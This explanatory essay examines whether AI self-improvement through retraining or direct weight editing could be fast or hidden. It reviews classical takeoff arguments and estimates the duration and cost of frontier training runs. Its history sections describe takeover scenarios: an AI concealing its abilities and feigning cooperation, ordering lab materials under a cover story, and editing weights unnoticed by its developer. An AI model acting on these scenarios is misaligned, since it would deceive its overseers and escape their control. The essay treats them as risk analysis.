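# Retraining versus self-rewriting: cost, duration and visibility of AI self-improvement

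## How does rewriting a program differ from retraining a neural network?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. In the classical version, the loop starts with a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. Early arguments about AI risk described such a program improving itself within hours, unseen by its makers. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, whose abilities depend on billions of numbers that no programmer typed in. Developers make large improvements to them mainly by training, which takes a great deal of calculation on specialised chips. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop "its own successor" without human help. This definition reflects the shift to neural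 networks, because it describes a system that builds another system rather than editing itself.

### Code and weights

A conventional program is a set of written instructions that a machine carries out, and a programmer changes its behaviour by editing the instructions and running the program again. In the computer game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. A few lines of code can play the game well by working out the column where the ball will land and moving the paddle there. Anyone who reads those lines can see what the program does, and someone who wants it to aim at the bricks can add a line, save the file and watch the new behaviour a second later.

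Most of what people want from AI can't be written in a few lines of code. For example, nobody has a list of rules that tells every handwritten 4 from every handwritten 9. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty by asking GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to design a small digit-reading network by reasoning alone, without seeing any example images. Its three networks averaged about 50% correct. A crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82%, and a network of the same shape trained on 60,000 labelled images got 97%.

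A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns input numbers into output numbers. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. The digit network takes in the brightness of 784 points in a picture, passes them through two layers of 32 units each, and ends in ten scores, one per digit, which requires about 26,500 weights. The code that defines such a network is tiny by comparison. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, used a different digit network, which has 5,994 weights and takes ten lines to define. Those ten lines are the same whether the network identifies digits well or produces noise, because only the weights differ.

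Large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions or trillions of weights (also called parameters). Researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), so they start with random ones and adjust them through training.

### How training sets the weights

The digit network shows the procedure at a size one can follow. The training program feeds in a picture, say of a 7, and the network returns ten scores, which at first mean nothing. A formula turns the gap between those scores and the right answer into a single number, the error. For every weight the program then calculates a slope: how much the error would grow if that weight were slightly larger. Finally it moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

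new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a weight of 0.080, a slope of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.077. One such adjustment changes almost nothing, but the program repeats the process through all 60,000 pictures, usually several times, and the error gradually falls. Researchers call this gradient descent, the gradient being the full set of slopes.

During training, nobody decides what a particular weight is for, which is why the resulting network is so hard to understand. Goworek and colleagues compared two networks that play Breakout. Astra had designed one around the landing-column rule, and it used only 4% of its weights. Two AI models, working separately, translated this network back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. The other network was produced by training and used nearly all its weights, most of which were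 small.

Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes, measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight per example, two to produce the answer and four to work out the slopes. One pass of the digit network through its 60,000 pictures therefore takes about ten billion FLOP, which a laptop finishes in seconds. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) models a hypothetical future system that can do AI research by itself and whose training took 10^29 FLOP, about ten billion billion times as much.

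Language models are trained in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model receives very large amounts of text and other data piece by piece and predicts each next piece. Nobody needs to label the answers, because the data already contains them. A pretrained model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues a text more readily than it follows an instruction.

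Training after pretraining is called post-training, and it takes two main forms. Fine-tuning repeats the same predict-and-correct routine on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. It starts from the pretrained weights, so it usually needs far less compute than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without example answers, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts also takes compute, and even a simple game can require hundreds of millions of moves.

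Once training ends and a developer deploys the model, its weights usually stay fixed, according to MIT News. A user who corrects the model in conversation changes its input but not its weights.

### What an AI can edit in seconds

In an AI project, the word "software" covers two very different things, the training code and the weights. People and AI systems can read and edit the training code like any other program. Running that code on data for long enough produces the weights.

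AI systems have become very good at editing training code. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by handing it a program that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still gives correct results. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Mythos Preview was no more capable at the end of the test than at the start, because its own weights had not changed, although the process closely resembles the classical picture of a machine that reads code, rewrites it, times the result and tries again. Faster training code can benefit only the next model, after somebody has run it.

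The delay matters more for edits meant to produce a smarter model, such as a new error formula or a better mix of data, than for edits meant to increase speed. Developers can measure speed with a timer, but to learn whether a model will reason better they have to train one, at least a small one, and small runs do not always predict large ones.

Some improvements don't have to wait for a new training run. Forethought's examples are better prompts (the instructions a model receives with each task), better use of tools, and methods that let the same model run on less compute. These change the code around a finished model and work at once. Forethought tentatively includes fine-tuning as well. Most other improvements to the training method have to wait for a training run, which Forethought estimated in 2025 took about three months for leading systems.

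### Editing the weights directly

An AI could in principle skip training and write better numbers directly into a neural network's file. Until late 2026 this had little practical importance, because nobody could tell which numbers to change beyond a few special cases. On 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could do it for small networks. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with 0.8 billion weights, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without any training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

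Within weeks, other researchers had models editing their own weights, which is about as close as a neural network can come to a program literally rewriting itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights made itself 6.6 percentage points more accurate on maths problems it had never seen, in a few hours on a single chip.

Maier (2026) found in *Weight-Space Programming* that the small model had mostly been failing MATH-500 because it got stuck repeating itself. Before the edit, 93% of its answers ran into the length limit; afterwards, 33% did. Astra had reduced the looping without adding any mathematical ability. The control experiment fits this reading, since a similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The 27-billion-weight model that edited itself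 also hit the length limit less often after its edit, so part of its improvement probably has the same cause. In five of its first eight sessions, it withdrew its edit.

The edits may also reflect little understanding. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B edited itself, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 11.8% to 62.2% in the best case. But in one of the two set-ups, random edits filtered by the same test did as well on those problems (32.8% against 31.9%), though not on the harder MATH-500. The reasons the model gave for its edits were often nonsense; one read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11."

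*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) came closest to the classical loop. A 27-billion-weight model wrote an edit to its own weights, the edited model wrote the next edit, and so on for five generations. Accuracy on test problems not used in the loop rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, and the fifth generation produced no improvement.

Editing weights directly works better on small, well-defined tasks than on repairs to a general language model. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) edited models to do six narrow tasks as accurately as models fine-tuned on the same examples, although the edited models did worse when the wording changed. In *WeightBench*, a benchmark of 42 weight-editing tasks, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that no AI agent's repair came close to one fitted by gradient descent.

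Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares writing weights directly to patching the compiled, machine-readable version of a program, when programmers would normally edit the source code. Goedecke finds the skill impressive but argues that training is still the best way to change a model. That seems right on present evidence, though it may not stay right for long. The late-2025 models that Goworek and colleagues tested could not write working weights at all, and less than a year later Astra could.

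### Cheap, quick and hidden

In the classical picture of self-improvement, a program rewrites its own code on the machine where it already runs. The edit therefore costs almost nothing, takes only as long as the thinking behind it, and gives people outside the machine nothing to notice.

The cost of training a neural network depends on the total compute, while the duration also depends on how many chips share the work. Forethought's hypothetical run of 10^29 FLOP lasts 100 days; on twice as many chips it would last 50 days and cost roughly the same, if the calculation divides cleanly among them. Conversely, someone with one chip can train a modest model slowly and at low cost.

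How secret AI self-improvement is depends on who is looking. In the classical scenarios, the seed AI improved itself without its makers noticing. When a company trains a new model in its own data centre, the staff who run the job know about it, but people outside may see only a large building that draws a lot of power. If an AI spent a few hours editing weights on one chip, people outside would not notice, and its developer might also miss it among many thousands of chips.

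### The argument from retraining

Many people have concluded from the difference between code and weights that the old worry no longer applies. Some hold only the part about speed. Forethought treats retraining as a possible objection to a "software intelligence explosion", meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone on a fixed stock of chips. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues on broader grounds that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The full argument goes further than either, and it runs as follows:

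1. Large gains in an AI system's capability need retraining.
2. Retraining a frontier model, one among the most capable in existence, is long, costly and visible.
3. So self-improvement cannot be sudden or covert.
4. So the classical danger, an AI that leaps far beyond human control before anyone notices, falls away.

The plausibility of the first two premises depends on what "retraining" means. If it means pretraining a new model from scratch, the second premise is most plausible, but the first is true only if post-training, better tools and prompts, and direct edits to the weights can't produce large gains. If it means any training at all, the first premise is easier to accept, but the second must hold even for a short round of fine-tuning. The last step also assumes that the danger came from suddenness and secrecy, and that a slower process people could watch would remove it.

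## What did the classical scenarios assume about speed and secrecy?

The classical picture of self-improvement comes from a few texts written between 1965 and 2014. They agree that a machine good at designing machines could set off a loop of improvement, but they differ widely on how long the loop would take. Those that describe it going unnoticed sometimes differ on who would fail to notice it.

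### An explosion with no timescale

The British statistician I. J. Good called the self-improvement loop an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good gave no figure for how long this would take.

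Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and correction, much as a child does, rather than by editing its own program. It would also be very expensive. Good guessed that $100 billion might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a brain, but doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, and perhaps not even that before the machine existed. Good thought a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself "gradually" by acquiring new equipment. Neither building the machine nor improving it this way would be quick, cheap or secret.

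In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument and added that the arrival of superhuman intelligence "may still be a great surprise". This is a weaker claim than saying it would be secret, since people often fail to foresee things that nobody is hiding.

### Fizzle or explode

The timescale of hours comes mostly from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", by which he meant a jump to far beyond anything else around, taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and happening inside one AI system rather than across the whole economy.

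The jump would start with a seed AI. At first it would be too weak to improve itself much, so programmers would help improve it until its own changes were large enough to lead to further changes. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI looks for a better way to store and recall information. If it finds one, it can write the new method into its own code and tackle the next problem with a better memory, whereas a neuroscientist who discovers how human memory works still has the same brain.

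Yudkowsky used bonds to illustrate the difference between steady and compounding growth. An investor who earns $10 a year in interest and spends it has received $30 after three years, so the total grows in a straight line. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns interest on those too. If y is the total, t is time and m is the rate, the first case is y = m × t. The second is dy/dt = m × y, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially, even though the brains producing it stay the same. If that knowledge also improved the brains, he argued, growth should be faster still, unless it stopped altogether.

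Self-improvement might well stop after some early gains. Yudkowsky gave the example of optimising compilers, programs that make other programs run faster. A compiler can speed itself up once, by perhaps 50%, but cannot gain any more by repeating the process. EURISKO, an early program that could modify its own rules, made some useful changes and then stopped improving.

In "Hard Takeoff", a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either peter out or explode. He thought it unlikely that its returns would diminish at exactly the rate needed for it to advance at a pace people could follow. He described the two outcomes using k, a number from nuclear physics that gives the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a chain reaction produces. Applied to AI, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement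 leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never passes two. If k is 1.5, the tenth round alone produces about 58 improvements and the twentieth about 3,300.

The mathematics alone does not support the prediction of hours. The bond equation gives smooth growth for any value of m, including one so small that doubling takes decades. And k counts improvements per round but does not specify how long a round lasts. Yudkowsky noted that the neutrons in a sphere of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second even when k is only 1.0006. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 rounds, so each must last less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If each round lasted three months, the same doubling would take almost three centuries. The prediction therefore requires a very short generation time, which is the length of a round from one AI system to its improved successor.

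### Free edits and spare computers

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting short rounds of self-improvement was that software is easy to edit. He wrote of an AI rewriting its source code directly in RAM, the computer's working memory.

The classical scenarios also rested on a belief that the world already had far more computing power than a mind needs. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected, from a "very rough eyeball estimate", that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind of roughly human ability, and that perhaps even one from 1996 could. Processors took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. On this view, researchers lacked the insight to use the machines properly. Once somebody supplied it, the gain would come all at once, because the hardware already existed. He expected the real explosion when an AI understood its own field well enough to rewrite the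 standard textbook.

"Hard Takeoff" describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over or rents large numbers of computers on the internet, many of them poorly defended in the case of a takeover. Yudkowsky allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI only ten times faster, which would by itself cut fifty years to five, still far longer than hours. But every later improvement would run on all the extra machines and be more likely to lead to others. This might raise k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, from just below 1 to above it.

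In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report reprinted in the debate volume, Yudkowsky wrote that a hard takeoff assumes an AI can make large gains with the computing power it has or can get quickly, without building chip factories or waiting through any other unavoidable long delay. The objection from retraining challenges this assumption, because a three-month training run is a long delay. It is unclear how often a self-improving AI could avoid one.

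### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt. In a fast one, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," and people would have to rely on preparations they had already made.

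Bostrom's case for the faster speeds starts from a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets out along with the rest of the chapter:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. In an invented example, a system scores 100, its recalcitrance is 10, and its developers put in 10 units of effort a month, so the score rises by 1 a month. If the system then adds effort equal to its own score, total effort jumps to 110, and the score rises by 11 in the first month, about 12 in the next, and more each month after that. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where most of the effort comes from the system itself.

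Bostrom expected effort to grow even before the crossover, because a machine near human level would attract money and attention. He also thought recalcitrance might be low. Programmers might be missing only one last insight. A system that could read might quickly absorb the whole internet, and its owners might make it many times larger just by buying more hardware.

A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* objected that these easy gains would probably be gone by then, because an AI that could read at great speed would already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The same reasoning applies to hardware, since a developer who could get a better system by buying more chips would not wait. The objection has held up well, as pretraining already uses vast amounts of text and very many chips. The missing insight is harder to rule out, because nobody can list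 the insights that researchers haven't had.

### Room for slower takeoffs

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that nobody could rule out a slow one. If every round of improvement needs a three-month training run, a takeoff in minutes or days is impossible, but Bostrom's moderate takeoff still leaves ample time for several rounds.

Yudkowsky also allowed for slower paths. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that the core argument didn't depend on FOOM taking only a week, and that a FOOM lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". An earlier post described an AI that can't improve itself but whose programmers raise it fairly smoothly to average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this less likely than an explosion but found nothing to rule it out. A third kind of AI, built to keep its goals intact through every change, would have to hold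 off on improvements until it had verified them.

Yudkowsky still considered two years short, and his reasoning relied on counting processor steps. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. The range from a week to a century is narrow compared with the range of all possible speeds, so it would be odd for an AI's pace to fall inside it. This argument works if progress keeps pace with the processor. But a three-month training run takes about 10^16 steps and completes only one cycle of self-improvement.

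Later writers have moved towards the longer timescales. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI compressing decades of scientific and technological progress into "years or months".

### One project or many

Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's claim that rapid self-improvement would be local, happening within a single project, as much as he doubted that it would be fast. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge suddenly and take over most industries. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the importance of computers earlier than almost anyone and was using its tools to build better ones,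 but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed.

Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities. No theorist will discover the principle that makes New York valuable and then build a vastly better city from scratch, because a city works mostly because of many details that depend on each other. If minds are like that, they improve gradually and in many places at once, and no single project gets far ahead.

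Hanson also estimated that, in Yudkowsky's scenario, a single AI's capability would have to double about sixty times for it to grow from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world. Over one week, that is a doubling every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribed the timetable. He said programmers would first spend "some number of years" pushing the AI up to the critical point. It would then improve a hundredfold to a millionfold before it had advanced nanotechnology, and further after that.

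Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting one AI to pull ahead was that AI systems couldn't share what they had learned. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and add it to a new program, and each project started almost from nothing. Now anyone can download an open model, such as the Qwen model in the weight-editing experiments, along with everything it learned in training. This makes Hanson's picture of progress spread over many projects more plausible, although a company that keeps its best weights private can still be ahead of everyone else.

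### A mind made of coefficients

A reader posting as luzr anticipated the argument from retraining by many years in a comment under "Hard Takeoff". Luzr thought Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that an AI's mind would be written mostly in code. The code would probably be fairly small, and people would already have optimised it well. Most of the mind would be a vast number of coefficients and connections produced by learning, as in a neural network. An AI could tune the code without gaining much, and might hardly be able to reorganise the coefficients at all, just as humans nearly understand a single neuron but not the whole brain.

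This describes today's systems very accurately, and better than anything in the post it answered. Yet luzr didn't think it ruled out a hard takeoff, because an AI could still build a better next-generation AI even if it couldn't improve itself. Another reader replied that, for an AI, building a better successor and improving itself are much the same.

Yudkowsky made a similar point the next day, but only about people. In explaining why human brains would be left behind, he described them as undocumented spaghetti code that nobody had designed for upgrading. That description fits a trained network rather well. If it is a reason to think that brains can't join a fast loop of self-editing, it is also a reason to doubt that neural networks can, at least until someone learns to understand and edit their weights.

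### Hidden from whom?

An AI's progress can be hidden from its developer, from governments or from the public, and the classical authors seldom said which they meant. Bostrom wrote "nobody", which includes all three. In a fast takeoff, progress can go unnoticed without any deception, because a process that takes an hour can finish before anyone looks.

Bostrom introduces deception later in the book, in a takeover scenario with four phases. In the first, human programmers do most of the work of improving a seed AI. In the second, the AI has become better at designing AI than they are, and its intelligence grows rapidly. In the third, the covert preparation phase, the AI makes its plans, conceals its abilities from the programmers and pretends to be cooperative. It acts openly only in the fourth, when it is strong enough to do without secrecy. Because the AI mainly needs to deceive its own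 developers, and mainly about its abilities and intentions, slow training would not necessarily prevent the deception. Programmers could follow every hour of a long training run in the second phase and still misjudge the finished system in the third.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether outsiders would notice what an AI was doing. Hanson pointed out that an AI that depended on distant factories would find it hard to build equipment "undetected". Yudkowsky answered that a clever enough AI could order custom proteins from a laboratory by post and invent a cover story to avoid raising alarm. The laboratory's staff would then be unaware of the AI's plan, as would anyone monitoring such orders, possibly including a government. Hanson remained struck by how much this required of a "week-old box" that had left no other mark on the world.

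Yudkowsky allowed for a FOOM of two years. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". In this version, the developer knows what is happening and hides it from governments and the public, as a secret weapons programme does. This secrecy depends little on speed, so slow training does not rule it out. It would fail if outsiders could detect the work itself, or if someone inside told them. Another 2008 commenter thought that an AI could probably keep itself hidden through a takeoff of six months.

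## How long does a frontier training run take, and what does it cost?

Training a frontier model takes months, about three by Forethought's 2025 estimate, whereas the classical timescale of hours depended on very short rounds of improvement. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, found that the runs behind the largest language models had grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Runs used to be much shorter; Epoch AI lists an image-recognition network from 2011 that trained in about four hours.

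### Working out the length of a run

The length of a run depends on four numbers:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top computing speed that training uses. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose a run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With four times as many chips, it takes about 36 days if the developer can keep all of them equally busy. At 25% utilisation, the original 100,000 chips take about 231 days.

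Those numbers are similar to the ones for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, based on details of the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. An H100-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the total could mean 100,000 chips for 102 days or 200,000 chips for 51. With 100,000 chips, the average power draw would be about 126 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. The FLOP and chip-hour estimates together imply a utilisation of about 56%, which is high, so at least one of them may be somewhat off.

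Newer runs are probably larger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, although there is little data on closed models after early 2025. If the trend held, a leading run in November 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 80 days for a run of that size and about ten days to repeat Grok 4's run.

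Developers have mostly used their extra chips to train larger models rather than to train models of the same size faster. Longer runs account for a factor of only about 1.4 in the fivefold annual growth in training compute, and more and better chips account for the rest. The length of a run is therefore partly a choice. A developer, or an AI system that controlled the developer's chips, could finish a run of last year's size in days or weeks.

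### What a run costs

The cost of a frontier training run depends on what one counts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts electricity and the share of the hardware's working life that the run uses. On that basis, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra about $30 million, and the cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's more recent growth figure is a factor of 3.5 a year, and it estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive known run over time. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

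Another method is to price a run as if the developer rented every chip by the hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The 145-day run in the example above uses about 347 million chip-hours, so it would cost about $520 million to $1.04 billion.

The hardware costs far more than any single run. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. But its owner can use it, or rent it out, for many runs.

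A run that costs as much as Grok 4's, $490 million, is therefore a modest expense for a leading developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it spends that much in less than five days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The estimates range from the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to about 1.7 million at OpenAI. If they had stopped all other work, SpaceXAI could have supplied Grok 4's chip-hours in 17 days and OpenAI in six.

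The cost of retraining is a serious barrier for a newcomer, or for an AI that has escaped its developer and has to pay for its own chips. It is a much weaker barrier for an AI working inside a company that already has the chips, where the main drawback of another run is that it delays the company's other work.

### Why adding chips stops helping

Quadrupling the number of chips rarely cuts a run to a quarter of its length, and beyond some point extra chips hardly help. One reason is that the chips have to exchange results. In a common arrangement, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works out the slopes for its own share of the training examples. The groups then average their slopes before the program adjusts the weights.

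Suppose the calculation for one adjustment takes ten seconds and exchanging the results takes one. With four times as many chips, the calculation takes 2.5 seconds but the exchange still takes one. Each adjustment takes 3.5 seconds instead of 11, so the run goes only 3.1 times as fast. With sixteen times as many chips, it goes only 6.8 times as fast. Engineers can hide some of the delay by exchanging one set of results while the chips calculate the next. But a frontier model is too large for a single chip, so the chips within each group also have to pass results to each other constantly.

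This is why developers prefer to put their chips close together, with very fast links between them. A large run is still possible over slower links between sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both trained across more than one cluster of chips.

Extra chips can also shorten a run only so far because the adjustments have to happen one after another, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. The examples that the program processes between two adjustments make up a batch, and using more chips usually means using a larger batch. A larger batch gives more reliable slopes, but once they are reliable enough, doubling the batch improves them very little, and the run needs almost as many adjustments as before. If a run needs 200,000 adjustments and each takes at least five seconds, it will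 last at least eleven and a half days, however many chips the developer uses.

Larger clusters also break down more often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes, and a cluster of 400,000 has one about every seven. A single failure can stop the whole run because all the chips must finish each adjustment before any can start the next. Developers regularly save copies of the weights so they can restart from the latest one, but they lose the work done since it was saved.

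### Why developers choose runs of months

These limits set a minimum length for a run, but they don't explain why developers let runs last for months but not years. A developer that wants a model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but starting later lets the developer use newer chips and training methods, which keep improving.

Epoch AI used this trade-off to estimate the longest run that makes sense. In a simple version of the argument, chips and methods together improve exponentially at a rate g per year, and the developer has to keep whatever it has on the starting day. A run that lasts d years must start d years before the deadline, when chips and methods are worse by a factor of e^(gd). The amount of useful training it completes by the deadline is then proportional to:

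d × e^(−gd)

The best length for a training run is d = 1/g, where g is the combined yearly rate at which training methods and chips improve. A longer run would lose more by starting with worse chips and methods than it would gain from the extra time. Epoch AI estimated that each year training methods become about three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the best length is about 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

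By the same formula, a three-month run achieves about two thirds as much as one of 8.6 months but occupies the chips for only about a third of the time. This is probably one reason developers stay well below the maximum. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a run that would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needs its chips to serve users and run experiments.

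The assumption that nothing can change after the start is too strict. Epoch AI believes that, with some engineering work, a developer can add new chips partway through a run. Developers can also adopt some new methods mid-run, such as a better mix of data. Both make long runs more attractive than the formula implies.

The formula also suggests that runs should get shorter if AI systems speed up AI research, because waiting for better methods would become worthwhile sooner. If methods became ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, the longest sensible run would fall from 8.6 months to about 4.6. Three months is therefore a poor estimate of how long retraining would take during rapid self-improvement.

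Epoch AI calculated that if runs had kept getting longer at the rate since 2020, they would have reached the limit around May 2027, though possibly as early as August 2025 or as late as September 2029. After that, compute could keep growing at the same rate only if developers added chips faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold a year. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

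### Experiments and other work around the run

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses only a small part of the company's research and development compute. Most of the rest goes into trial runs of various sizes, testing new ideas, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimated the split for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They could include MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, because each disclosed its compute spending when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

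| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs in the table include post-training as well as pretraining. The percentages are rough, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. MiniMax's share would be at least 12% without its video models. The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main expense at any of the three companies.

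OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's compute.

For an AI trying to build a better successor, finding out what to train may be a bigger obstacle than the training. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could match their results for a fraction of the original cost, so they expected companies catching up to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

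The same reasoning applies to an AI researcher that can predict which ideas will work, since it could skip many experiments. One that only comes up with ideas faster would still have to test them, and the tests would compete for the same chips.

### The gap between releases

Because of this other work, the time from one frontier model to the next is longer than a training run. In early 2025, Forethought put the gap between releases at one to two years, several times the length of a run. Some of the work overlaps, because researchers can develop methods for the next model while the current one trains.

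By late 2026 the gap between new versions was much shorter. In mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the two highest scores on a capability index that combines many tests, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had taken the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Two months is too short to plan, run and test a three-month pretraining run, so the companies must either have started work on the new versions before releasing the old ones or have improved existing models by further training.

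Z.ai seems to have taken the second route. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which should have roughly 3 trillion weights, was then behind schedule. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights, so the company made progress despite the delay.

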